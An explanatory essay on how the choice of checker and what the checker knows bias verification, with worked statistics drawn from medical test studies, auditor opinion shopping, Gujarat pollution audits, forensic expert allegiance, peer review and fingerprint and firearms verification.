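The reference test may be right about all 9 patients, but nobody has used it on the other 211. In the FDA's example, both tests are wrong about 7 of those, missing 6 ill patients and flagging 1 healthy one. The new test's true sensitivity is 86.3%, but the revised results put it at 97.8%.

| | Compared with the old test | After rechecking disagreements | True value |
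|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent sensitivity | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Apparent specificity | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Agreement | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |

Rechecking can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so agreement can't fall. Even if coin flips settled the 9 disagreements, they would match the new test about half the time, and agreement would rise to about 98%.

Defenders of the method have argued that its specificity estimates have little bias, typically less than those from a comparison with culture. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, disputes this with an example from the published literature. In the FDA's example, the defenders would be right about specificity, since the revised figure is 0.6 points from the truth and the original is 2.2 points away. But the error in sensitivity grows from 4.6 points to 11.5. The improvement in specificity does little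 to make up for this, and researchers can't tell how large either error is without checking the agreements.

The third test can still show which of the two is right more often when they disagree. To estimate accuracy, researchers must also apply an accurate reference test to some cases where the two agree. If they pick those cases at random, they can weight them as in the earlier example.

Some researchers still follow this practice. In *Evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of two point-of-care tests for COVID-19*, the researchers worried that their laboratory reference test might be wrong, so they gathered antibody results, further laboratory tests and hospital records for patients whose results disagreed. They also adjusted for errors in the reference test using a statistical method that didn't rely on rechecking. In *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, which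 assessed a test for infected joints, the researchers took the approach the FDA prefers. They investigated the disagreements and reported what they found, but used the original results to calculate the test's performance.

### How large are these biases in published studies?

Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) looked for the effect of such flaws in 487 studies of medical tests, drawn from 31 meta-analyses. Within each meta-analysis, they compared studies that had a given flaw with studies that didn't. They measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is

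(ill patients flagged × healthy patients cleared) / (ill patients missed × healthy patients flagged).

A useless test scores 1, and better tests score higher. The test in the running example scores (80 × 810) / (20 × 90) = 36.

Studies that used two or more reference standards reported odds ratios about 60% higher on average than studies that used one. The difference was not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 10% lower to 190% higher, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a very large one. The effect also varied between meta-analyses, as one would expect if its direction depends on which mistakes the second check makes. Studies with incorporation reported odds ratios 40% higher, but there were only 24 of them, and the interval was just as wide. For partial verification, the difference was 10%, again not significant.

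The small figure for partial verification is less reassuring than it looks, because partial verification can leave the odds ratio unchanged. In the running example, checking only a tenth of the negatives divides the counts of missed and correctly cleared patients by ten, so the odds ratio remains 36.

| | Accurate check for everyone | A tenth of negatives checked | Follow-up after a negative | First result counts in the diagnosis |
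|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 97.6% | 88.9% | 89.5% |
| Apparent specificity | 90% | 47.4% | 90.1% | 100% |
| Agreement rate | 89% | 64% | 90% | 98% |
| Diagnostic odds ratio | 36 | 36 | 73 | infinite |

Rutjes and colleagues point out that their measure may miss biases that push sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions. Partial verification typically does this, so their analysis reveals little about how much it distorts results. Differential verification doubles the odds ratio in the example, which makes an average increase of 60% plausible, but the example doesn't strengthen the evidence for that estimate.

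Newer evidence is no more conclusive. Boschetti, Nilius and colleagues (2024), in *Design-related bias in studies investigating diagnostic tests for venous thromboembolic diseases*, analysed 308 studies of tests for blood clots and related disorders. Studies with possible flaws in "flow and timing", a rating that covers verification as well as issues such as delays between tests, had odds ratios 21% higher, with an interval from 28% lower to 122% higher. Their sensitivity was higher for ultrasound and other imaging, but lower for laboratory tests, the group that includes D-dimer. Because the rating mixes several flaws, this doesn't refute the account of the D-dimer study, but it is a good reason not to assume that the bias always makes a test look more accurate.

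### Outcomes that only one decision reveals

Medical researchers could, in principle, have checked the patients they left out. Many other decisions make such a check impossible. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approves them, and a court learns whether defendants return for trial only if it releases them. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes are ever known.

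Suppose a loan officer approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 540 of them repay, so 90% of her approvals were correct. Her overall accuracy also depends on how many of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid, which can't be determined from the lender's records. It is 94% if none of them would have repaid and 54% if all of them would have.

The lender could try to estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid by looking at approved applicants with similar incomes and credit histories. This is the same correction as in the medical case, and it has the same weakness. If the officer also interviewed the applicants and rejected those whose plans made no sense, the rejected applicants were probably worse risks than the approved ones who looked the same on paper. The lender would then overestimate how many good applicants she had turned away.

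If the lender assigns applicants to officers at random, a lenient officer will approve some people whom a strict one would have rejected. Whether those people repay is evidence about the strict officer's rejections. But the lender still learns nothing about the applicants whom every officer would reject.

Someone auditing an automated system usually has more control, because the transcripts still exist and a human can review any of them. The auditor can then choose and record the chance of reviewing each case. But many auditors focus on a particular kind of case, and *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* proves that simply averaging the reviewed outcomes can then give the wrong answer, no matter how many reviews there are.

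Take the paper's example of scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and suppose that auditors review every case above 0.5 and 10% of the others. If true quality equals the score, the true mean is 0.5, but the average of the reviewed cases approaches

(0.75 + 0.1 · 0.25) / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.70.

If quality is instead one minus the score, the true mean is still 0.5 but the estimate is about 0.30.

The bias can also make a worse system look better. Suppose a second system's quality is 1 whenever its score is 0.5 or less, and 1 minus the score otherwise. Its true mean is 0.625, higher than the first system's 0.5. But the auditors mostly review the cases where it does badly, so the average of those reviews is about 0.32, compared with 0.70 for the first system. Further reviews chosen the same way would only make the auditors more confident in the wrong ranking.

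Counting each low-scoring review ten times restores the true means of 0.5 and 0.625. The paper recommends a refinement that also uses the scores of the cases nobody reviewed:

estimate = average of F + average of (A/π) · (Y − F).

F is the automated score, Y is the reviewer's score, and π is the chance that the case gets a review. A is 1 if the case is reviewed and 0 otherwise, so unreviewed cases add nothing to the second average. The first average is the estimate from the automated scores alone, and the second corrects its bias. For the second system, the first average is 0.5 and the correction adds 0.125. When the automated scores match the reviews more closely, the gaps that need weighting are smaller and the estimate varies less.

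The method has two conditions. The decision to review a case may depend on its transcript and score, but not on anything else that predicts what the reviewer will find. Every kind of case must also have some minimum chance of review. The medical corrections need much the same conditions, but medical researchers usually have to reconstruct why doctors ordered a test. An auditor can make sure the conditions hold by setting the chances of review in advance and having a computer draw the cases at random.

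Setting a low minimum chance of review saves money but makes the estimate less precise. A case with a 1% chance of review counts 100 times if it is drawn, so one unusual case can move the whole estimate. But in an experiment on sorting customer-support tickets, an algorithm built on this estimate picked the best model in all 40 trials while cutting the cost of human review by about 90%.

The proof assumes that the human reviewer is unbiased. Weighting corrects for which cases someone checked, but it can't correct a biased reviewer's mistakes. In the medical example with follow-up, researchers check all 1,000 patients, so every weight is 1 and the apparent sensitivity stays at 88.9%.

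## What happens when the audited party chooses the checker?

Neither of the manager's two colleagues would have changed their verdict if someone else had asked. She gained agreement purely by selection, picking the colleague who already leaned her way. A checker may also drift, judging a case more favourably because of who hired them. Selection and drift can produce identical records but need different remedies. Choosing checkers at random prevents selection, but they may still drift if the audited party pays them.

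### Companies that change their auditor

Companies hire the accounting firms that audit them and can dismiss them. The firm usually gives a clean opinion on the accounts, but it may issue a modified one, most often to warn that the company might not survive. Managers have good reason to avoid such warnings, which can lower the share price and make it harder to raise money. Choosing an auditor to get a better opinion is called opinion shopping.

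Comparing a new auditor's first opinion with the old auditor's last can miss successful opinion shopping, because the two opinions cover different years. Some US researchers concluded from this comparison that opinion shopping doesn't work, since the new opinion is generally no better than the old one. But suppose a company's finances worsen, it replaces its auditor, and the new auditor gives it a clean opinion, just as the old one did a year earlier. The comparison shows no gain, even if the old auditor would now have issued a warning.

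Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, instead estimated what opinion each company would have received had it made the opposite choice. His method starts with a statistical model of how likely a company is to receive a modified opinion, given its finances, its previous opinion and whether it changed auditor. The data include companies that kept their auditors, which the earlier tests left out. The model then gives two probabilities for every company:

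- p(keep), the chance of a modified opinion if the company keeps its auditor;
- p(change), the chance of a modified opinion if it hires a new one.

If companies shop for opinions, they should be more likely to change auditor when doing so would lower their chance of an unfavorable opinion by more. Lennox found this pattern among British companies.

Lennox then tested US companies, where stricter disclosure rules should make opinion shopping harder. *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (2002) compared 828 dismissals of auditors between 1996 and 1998 with 18,445 cases in which the company kept its auditor, and found the same pattern. In 142 of the dismissals, or 17%, the model predicted a better opinion from a new auditor. Changing auditor lowered the chance of a modified opinion by an average of 18 percentage points in these cases, but raised it by 1.7 points in the other 686. Across all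 the dismissals, the chance fell by less than 2 points on average, which helps explain why the simpler comparison did not detect the pattern.

The 17% includes any company that changed auditor to save money, as long as the model also predicted a better opinion, so it doesn't show how many companies changed auditor to get a better opinion. The method also assumes that companies that change auditor are like companies with similar accounts that don't. If managers tend to change auditors when they privately know that business is improving, the new auditors' milder opinions may be deserved.

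Two other findings make shopping more plausible. The 142 dismissals came an average of 49 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 105 days for the others. Managers may have waited until they could guess what the old auditor would conclude. At companies with an audit committee, a group of directors who oversee the audit, the committee approved 38% of the suspected shopping dismissals and 65% of the rest.

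Most later research has also found opinion shopping. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, found it among Spanish companies that changed audit firm, but not at the level of the individual partner in charge of the audit, where an earlier study had found it in China. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* reports successful shopping for clean opinions on companies' internal financial controls, mainly where audit firms compete hard for clients. These studies use Lennox's method, so they also depend on its assumption about companies that change auditor. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) points out that a company can also shop without changing auditor, by staying with one it already knows to be amenable.

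### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Researchers studying company accounts have to predict what another auditor would have written, but a team studying pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat could measure the emissions again. Factories there that are likely to pollute heavily must file a yearly audit of their emissions, and they normally choose and pay the auditor. Auditors often charged less than it cost to take the readings, which suggests that some never took them.

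In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to change the audit rules for two years at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, while plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to back-check, or repeat, a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

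Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney gas, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Careless measurement would have scattered the readings on both sides of the limit, so the auditors were probably inventing readings that met the limit without being suspiciously low.

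For all pollutants together, the results were roughly as follows.

| | Plant chooses and pays the auditor | Reformed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Excess in the auditors' figure | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The reform therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. It also reduced average pollution, which six months after the last audits was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. A few very dirty plants account for part of this difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, who face the harshest penalties from the regulator and so had the most to lose from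 an accurate report.

The experiment can't show how much of the combined effect came from randomly assigning auditors, because every reformed plant received the whole package of reforms. To isolate the effect of random assignment, the researchers would have needed another group of plants with the same fees, back-checks and bonuses but a free choice of auditor, and they had too few plants for that.

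Even a study with more plants might not find a single effect for each part of the package, because the parts probably depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win auditors business, which would weaken the threat of back-checks. If auditors were assigned at random but the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring, auditors would still have reason to make up the readings. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that the bonus mattered. When it began, the pollution levels that auditors reported at the reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. But everyone in the reformed group became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so something else that changed that year could explain the jump.

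The experiment also provides evidence on whether plants had been selecting lenient auditors or auditors had been drifting towards their clients. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at reformed plants than at plants that had hired it. Across all firms, the difference was 15 percentage points. Selection of lenient firms can't explain the result, because the same firms reported differently depending on who had hired them and who was checking. A stricter comparison, which subtracts the back-check from each reading, gives a smaller within-firm effect (0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 across all firms) that is not statistically significant. The evidence for drift is good but not overwhelming, and much of the drift was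 plainly deliberate.

### Experts who work for one side

Deliberate falsification is less likely when a psychologist testifies in court, but each side still hires its own experts. Lawyers look for people who will support their case, so, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains, records of real trials can't show whether being hired changes an expert's opinion. Suppose experts score how dangerous an offender is, and write s(P) for the score an expert would give when working for the prosecution and s(D) for the score the same expert would give when working for the defence. The average gap between the two sides' experts is then

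gap = E[s(P) − s(D) | hired by P] + (E[s(D) | hired by P] − E[s(D) | hired by D]),

where E means "average". The first term is drift, the change in a prosecution expert's score that comes from working for the prosecution. The term in brackets is selection, the difference that would remain if the prosecution's experts had worked for the defence too. Trial records show only the sum.

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013) ruled out selection effects by assigning experts to sides at random. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same sex offender case files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, a retired lawyer spent 15 minutes with the experts, arguing for the side he supposedly represented. Only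 four experts guessed that the case was not real.

Adversarial allegiance is the tendency of experts to favour the side they work for. Murrie and colleagues found it in experts scoring offenders on a common checklist for psychopathy, on which a score of 30 or more usually signals danger. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about 3 points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. When the researchers paired each prosecution expert with each defence expert, as a trial would, the prosecution's score was more than 6 points higher in 29% of the pairs. Ordinary scoring error should produce a gap that large less than 3% of the time. The difference between the sides was smaller on a second instrument, which predicts reoffending.

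A brief meeting and a few hundred dollars were enough to produce allegiance, so it may well be stronger in real cases, where experts spend weeks with a legal team and hope it will hire them again. The experts seemed unaware of their allegiance. When the researchers asked who was most vulnerable to this bias, the experts tended to name people unlike themselves. Those in public jobs suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

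Experts may be more likely to favour the side that hired them when the evidence is weak. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises an experiment in which 100 specialists reviewed a police interview with a child. The researchers varied who had supposedly hired the specialists and how suggestive the interviewer's questions were. Experts can also favour a client without changing the score. According to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*, defence evaluators preferred to report an offender's chance of reoffending within 5 years, while prosecution evaluators preferred to report the chance within 10. Both figures can be correct, so a check of the scoring would not detect this preference.

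Selection may still matter in court. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whose death-penalty cases they would accept. Of these, 140 would work for either side or the court, 42 would refuse all such cases, and 6 would work only for the court. The other 18 would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and none would work for the prosecution but not the defence. On a nine-point scale of support for the death penalty, those 18 averaged 2.0, while the 140 willing to work for either side or the court averaged 3.3.

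But refusals alone hardly change whom each side can hire. The prosecution could choose among 140 experts with an average score of 3.3, and the defence among 158 averaging about 3.2. Lawyers' choices within those pools probably matter much more, since scores among the 140 ranged from 1 to 6.3. Neal's survey shows how much the experts' attitudes differ, but not whether those attitudes affect their conclusions about a defendant.

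### Authors who suggest their reviewers

Scientific journals often ask authors to suggest experts who could review their paper. The editor decides whom to invite, and the authors don't pay the reviewers, so any bias should come mostly from the choice of reviewers.

*Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably* (Acuna, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2022) studied 7,965 neuroscience papers submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012. The journal accepted 89% of papers when the authors had suggested all the reviewers, 79% when they had suggested some, and 67% when all the reviewers came from the editor.

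Perhaps researchers with good papers suggest better-known reviewers, who are then more likely to be invited and to agree. Acuna and colleagues could test whether paper quality explained the gap, because many papers had both author-suggested and editor-chosen reviewers. They converted the recommendations to a scale on which, for example, major and minor revisions are one point apart. Author-suggested reviewers rated papers 0.36 points higher than editor-chosen reviewers did across all papers, and 0.22 points higher when both kinds reviewed the same paper.

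About 60% of the gap therefore remains when the paper is the same, so differences between papers explain at most about 40%. This split is rough because the second comparison covers only 2,488 papers, and editors may have had particular reasons for mixing reviewers on those. It also applies only to the scores. The 22-point gap in acceptance rates can't be split this way because each paper received only one final decision.

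Authors also seem to know who will dislike their work. About a quarter of them named people they did not want as reviewers, and editors occasionally invited one anyway. On 42 papers that also had a reviewer chosen by the editor, the unwanted reviewers gave scores 0.80 points lower than the editor's choices did. The sample is small, but the difference is more than three times the one in favour of suggested reviewers.

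Some of the leniency may arise because reviewers choose whether to review. Reviewers suggested by authors accepted 46% of invitations, compared with 59% for reviewers chosen by the editor. If people who like the paper tend to accept more often, the authors' list will look more favourable than it would if everyone on it had reviewed the paper.

### Did they want leniency or competence?

A party that chooses its own checker can say it wanted the best one. Authors often know better than an editor does which reviewers understand their subject. A company with complicated accounts may need a specialist, and if its old auditor was issuing needless warnings, a better auditor will issue fewer. Lennox's test can't rule out this explanation, because it can't distinguish a company that changes auditor to escape a mistaken warning from one that changes to escape a correct one.

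Chen, Francis and Hou's *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2017) lends the reply some support. It examined US companies that stayed with their audit firm but moved to another of its offices, and found that the moves helped them avoid warnings about their survival. An earlier version, *Same-Firm Audit Office Switches, Opinion Shopping and Earnings Quality*, reports a stronger effect for moves to larger offices and to specialists in the company's industry. According to Smith School of Business' summary, *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?*, the study concluded that the companies were mostly seeking better information rather than trying to hide bad news.

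Other evidence suggests that companies switch auditors to find a more lenient one. DeFond and Zhang, with a co-author, conclude that companies that switch look for auditors who will let them change accounting estimates opportunistically. A study summarised by the American Accounting Association found that companies shopped for clean opinions on internal controls more often when investors were enthusiastic about the market. A company's need for a competent auditor shouldn't depend on that enthusiasm. Companies probably seek both competence and leniency, and the mix may differ between a move to a specialist office and a move to a more compliant firm.

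To tell them apart, researchers need to know how often the chosen checkers are right, not only how often they object. Suppose 1,000 companies include 50 that will fail within a year. Their current auditors issue warnings for 100 of them, and two possible replacements would each issue 60.

| | Present auditors | More lenient auditors | More competent auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies warned | 100 | 60 | 60 |
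| Warned, among the 50 that fail | 40 | 20 | 45 |
| Warned, among the 950 that survive | 60 | 40 | 15 |
| Failure rate after a clean opinion | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0.5% |

Both replacements cut the number of warnings by 40%, so a company shopping for a clean opinion would be equally pleased with either, but the lenient auditors miss more failures while the competent ones miss fewer. Researchers could therefore check whether companies that received a clean opinion after changing auditor fail more often than similar companies that received one from an auditor they had kept. This comparison is imperfect because a warning can itself push a company into failure by frightening lenders. A lenient auditor may save some companies by not issuing a warning, which would make the leniency look less harmful to accuracy than it was.

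Peer reviewers' judgments can rarely be checked against a public fact, as auditors' can when a company fails. Acuna and colleagues found that author-suggested reviewers had a somewhat stronger publication record, as expected if authors chose for competence, but that editors rated their reviews as slightly worse. Neither finding settles which group reviews better, because the editors knew which reviewers they had chosen themselves. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* reports that, at two journals, the final decision agreed more closely with the other reviewers than with those the authors suggested. That might mean that the other reviewers were more accurate, or only that editors listened to them more.

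An experiment could separate more cleanly the motives of choosing a checker for competence and choosing one for leniency. The audited party would rank several qualified checkers before anyone has seen the case. The researchers would then assign one of them at random and measure the truth independently, as the back-checks did in Gujarat. Under either motive, the party's favourites should raise fewer false alarms than the checkers it ranked lower, but they should catch more real faults if it ranks for competence and fewer if it ranks for leniency.

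Letting an audited party choose a lenient checker may do less harm than a badly designed rule that removes the choice. Lennox (1998), in *Bankrupcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure*, found that British managers changed auditors to avoid unfavourable reports, but that the change itself made reports less accurate because the new auditor knew less about the company. He concluded that requiring companies to replace their auditors at regular intervals, as a European proposal recommended, could reduce the accuracy of audit reports.

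## Does a checker who knows the first conclusion tend to confirm it?

A second examiner who has no stake in a case may still know what the first examiner concluded. Forensic laboratories are a good place to study the effect of that knowledge, because second examinations are routine there and laboratories differ in how much they tell the second examiner.

### How laboratories verify a fingerprint

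A finger that touches a surface may leave a latent print, a partial and often smudged impression of the skin's ridges. Examiners compare it with exemplar prints, which police take from known people under controlled conditions. *Latent Print Examination and Human Factors* (2012), by the Expert Working Group on Human Factors in Latent Print Analysis, describes the usual four-step procedure. In the first step, analysis, the examiner studies the latent print and decides whether it has enough detail to be worth comparing. In the second, comparison, the examiner looks at the two prints side by side. In the third, evaluation, the examiner concludes that the same finger made both prints (identification), that different fingers made them (exclusion), or that the result is inconclusive. Some examiners require a fixed number of matching features for an identification, such as 8 or 12, while others rely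 on judgment.

The fourth step is verification by a second examiner, who knows the first conclusion at some laboratories (open verification) but not at others (blind verification).

*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) reports that most verification is open, meaning that the checker knows the first examiner's conclusion. It also reports that laboratories routinely verify identifications, but that practice varies for other conclusions. In the researchers' initial test of 169 examiners, the examiners wrongly excluded 7.5% of the pairs that came from the same finger but wrongly identified only 0.1% of the pairs that came from different fingers. A laboratory that verifies only identifications therefore does not check for the more common error. This partial verification is understandable because a false identification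 can send an innocent person to prison.

Verifying only identifications also makes blind verification impossible. Even if the laboratory hides the first examiner's name and notes, the second examiner can infer the conclusion from being asked to check it. To keep verifiers blind, the laboratory has to send them some exclusions and inconclusive results too.

### The Brandon Mayfield case

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a latent print on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI. A computer search returned 20 candidates, and the fourth-ranked was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Terry Green, an FBI examiner, identified Mayfield as the source. John Massey, a retired examiner working on contract, verified the identification, and Michael Wieners, the head of the unit, also agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6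 May. Kenneth Moses, an expert appointed by the court, agreed with the identification too. On 19 May, Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield went free the next day.

The US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General investigated the error in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) and found that Mayfield's and Daoud's fingerprints were unusually similar. Green had marked 15 features that the latent print seemed to share with Mayfield's finger. Ten were broadly consistent with both men's fingers, but the other five did not exist on Daoud's. Green had apparently seen them in Mayfield's exemplar and then read them into blurred parts of the latent print.

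Investigators disagreed about whether open verification had contributed to the error. A panel of outside experts that the FBI convened soon afterward called the later examinations "tainted" by knowledge of Green's conclusion. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General, which had more time and evidence, did not find enough support for this. Massey had declined an interview and left no notes of his reasoning. But he had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints instead of relying on digital copies, and he didn't depend on Green for work or promotion. Wieners admitted that his respect for Green and Massey had biased him, but he was not the formal verifier. The investigators also gave weight to Moses's agreement, because he was an outsider with no FBI colleagues to contradict.

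Moses's agreement is good evidence that workplace pressure wasn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't show how he would have judged the prints without knowing the FBI's conclusion. Massey and Wieners knew that conclusion, and Moses evidently did too, since he later described his mind shifting "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification" after he found eight matching features.

Ulery and colleagues' data make the agreement in the Mayfield case look more suspicious. In their initial test, examiners made six false identifications, each on a different pair of prints. Other examiners, who didn't know about these mistakes, made 143 decisions on the same pairs, and none repeated the mistake. These pairs were also difficult lookalikes from searches of the FBI's database. In the Mayfield case, all three people who reviewed Green's identification endorsed it.

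We know about the Mayfield fingerprint error because the verifier missed it. Verifiers catch many less convincing errors before they lead to an arrest, so the errors that become famous are probably unusually hard to spot. An examiner who didn't know the first conclusion might also have matched the print to Mayfield.

The FBI's wider record may be better evidence than this one case. Wieners said that he had not had to settle a single disagreement between an examiner and a verifier since becoming unit chief in 2001, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. The Inspector General's office suggested that the first examiners may have been very careful, or that verification was a weak check. In Ulery and colleagues' test, an independent examiner reproduced 85% of identifications on pairs that the first examiner had rated as medium or easier, and 55% on harder pairs. The test prints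 were harder than those in much real casework, and FBI examiners may have settled some differences informally. Still, it is hard to believe that independent examiners would have had so few disputes.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended blind verification even though it hadn't found that open verification caused the error. By the time it published *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), the FBI laboratory had written procedures for blind verification. The laboratory also required examiners to record their analysis of a latent print before they saw any exemplar, which makes it harder to read the exemplar's features into the latent print.

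### Blind and open checks of firearms evidence

Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases to judge whether the same gun fired them. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, cite only one empirical study of how verification affects this work. The original is by Mattijssen, Witteman and colleagues (2020), *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison casework*. In real European casework, the second examiner disagreed with 42.3% of the first examiner's proposed conclusions when blind, and with 12.5% when aware of them. The odds of disagreement, which are the chance of disagreeing divided by the chance of agreeing, were therefore

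0.423/0.577 ≈ 0.73 when blind, and 0.125/0.875 ≈ 0.14 when open,

or about five times higher when blind. The examiners were judging how strongly the marks supported a conclusion, so a disagreement could be one of degree.

The effect was larger when the first examiner had higher professional status than the second, such as permission to testify in court. This suggests that the second examiners were deferring to the first. Scurich and Albright call it clear evidence of bias, but deferring to a senior colleague can be sensible if senior colleagues are more often right.

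The study can't show whether the deference did any harm, because nobody knows which gun fired the bullets in real casework. Suppose the first examiner is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. A blind examiner disagrees with 423 of the conclusions, including 40 of the wrong ones, while an open verifier disagrees with only 125. If the open verifier drops disagreements without regard to who is right, about 12 of the 40 errors are still caught. But if the verifier defers to the first examiner's notes only when the first examiner is right, all 40 could still be caught, with 298 fewer disagreements with correct conclusions. Both scenarios produce the same disagreement rates, so the rates alone can't distinguish them. The comparison also assumes that the blind and open procedures received similar cases.

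Proficiency tests have known answers. In a 2023 test that Scurich and Albright discuss, 19% of responses to the three harder comparisons were false identifications. One participant who made such an error had shown the conclusions to a colleague for verification, and the colleague agreed without further discussion. A colleague who had not seen them, with the same error rate as the other participants, would have made the same mistake about one time in five.

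That estimate may be too low for a colleague at the same laboratory. The test bullets varied from kit to kit, and some kits may have had bullets with more misleading marks. Some participants also assumed that at least one bullet had to match, and a colleague might have assumed the same. Hiding the first conclusion doesn't remove a shared expectation. In casework, a submission form that asks the laboratory to match some bullets to a particular gun can influence both examiners, even if the second is blind.

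An error at Rhode Island's crime laboratory, revealed in 2024, is harder to explain as independent mistakes. Three examiners concluded that the same gun had fired two cartridge cases, although visible differences between the cases ruled this out. In the 2023 test, only one of 279 responses to a similarly easy comparison was a false identification. That test used bullets, so the rate is only a rough guide, but three examiners would rarely make such a mistake independently. Scurich argues in Scientific American (2025) that open verification compounded the problem.

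### Experts who became more cautious

Knowing someone else's conclusion can also make experts less willing to report a match. In *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) gave 43 fingerprint experts the same six comparisons. Fifteen received only the images. Another 12 also received a worksheet of conclusions, supposedly by a competent examiner. The remaining 16 received conclusions supposedly by an internationally recognised expert, along with a copy of an official report. The added information biased the experts against identification, and it had a stronger effect on 86 medical students who did the same task. The students made 46 errors and the experts made 4, with only twice as many students as experts.

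A cautious verifier may reject false identifications that a deferential one would accept, but may also call some correct ones inconclusive. Both verifiers' verdicts depend on the first examiner's conclusion. Deference makes the agreement rate too high, and this kind of caution could make it too low.

The experts may have been cautious because they were in an experiment. Someone given another person's conclusions by a researcher may suspect that some are deliberately wrong. An FBI verifier who had hardly ever seen a colleague reject an identification had much less reason to be suspicious. This is only a guess, and the experiment was small, but such suspicion would explain why the results differ from those in real firearms casework.

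The research doesn't show whether blind or non-blind verification produces more accurate results. *Blind Verifications in Friction Ridge Examinations* (2025) says this is unclear for fingerprints. It is a research-needs document from OSAC, a US forensic standards organisation run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). OSAC knows of no complete, well-designed and published study of the costs and benefits, and acknowledges that its own guidance recommends blind verification in several situations without data to support it. Because blind verification is expensive, OSAC wants researchers to measure any advantage it has.

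Scurich and Albright go much further. They argue that open verification has no legitimate justification and is worse than ineffective, because it gives the impression that examiners reached the same conclusion independently. This goes beyond the evidence as a claim about the accuracy of final reports, since a second examiner who reads the first one's notes might notice a feature that both would otherwise have missed.

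Their argument is stronger about the value of agreement as evidence. If the second examiner usually adopts the first conclusion, agreement adds little evidence that the conclusion is right, even if deferring makes the final report more accurate.

### Checking one's own work months later

An examiner who has forgotten a case can also check it blind. Ulery and colleagues gave each of 72 examiners from their initial test 25 pairs of prints. The examiner had judged those pairs about seven months earlier but was not told so. The researchers knew which prints came from the same finger, and they included 226 cases in which an examiner had made a false exclusion.

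The examiners repeated 68 of these errors (30.1%) and changed their answers on the other 69.9%. Only 47 of the changed answers were correct identifications. Another 97 were inconclusive, and in 14 cases the examiners decided that the latent print wasn't worth comparing. The self-check therefore reveals 70% of the errors if the laboratory investigates every changed answer, but corrects only 21% by itself.

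From the initial test, Ulery and colleagues estimated that a different examiner, working independently, would have disagreed with 81% of the false exclusions.

| | Same examiner, seven months later | Different examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a false exclusion | 30.1% | 19.2% |
| Makes a false exclusion where the first examination did not | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| False exclusions that remain if the laboratory checks every exclusion (8.8% before checking) | 2.7% | 1.7% |

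The first two figures in the right-hand column differ, which means that people's errors are related. A different examiner was about three and a half times as likely to make a false exclusion when the first examiner had made one, probably because some pairs mislead many people. The same examiner was ten times as likely, which suggests that examiners also have their own habits, such as excluding too readily when prints look different.

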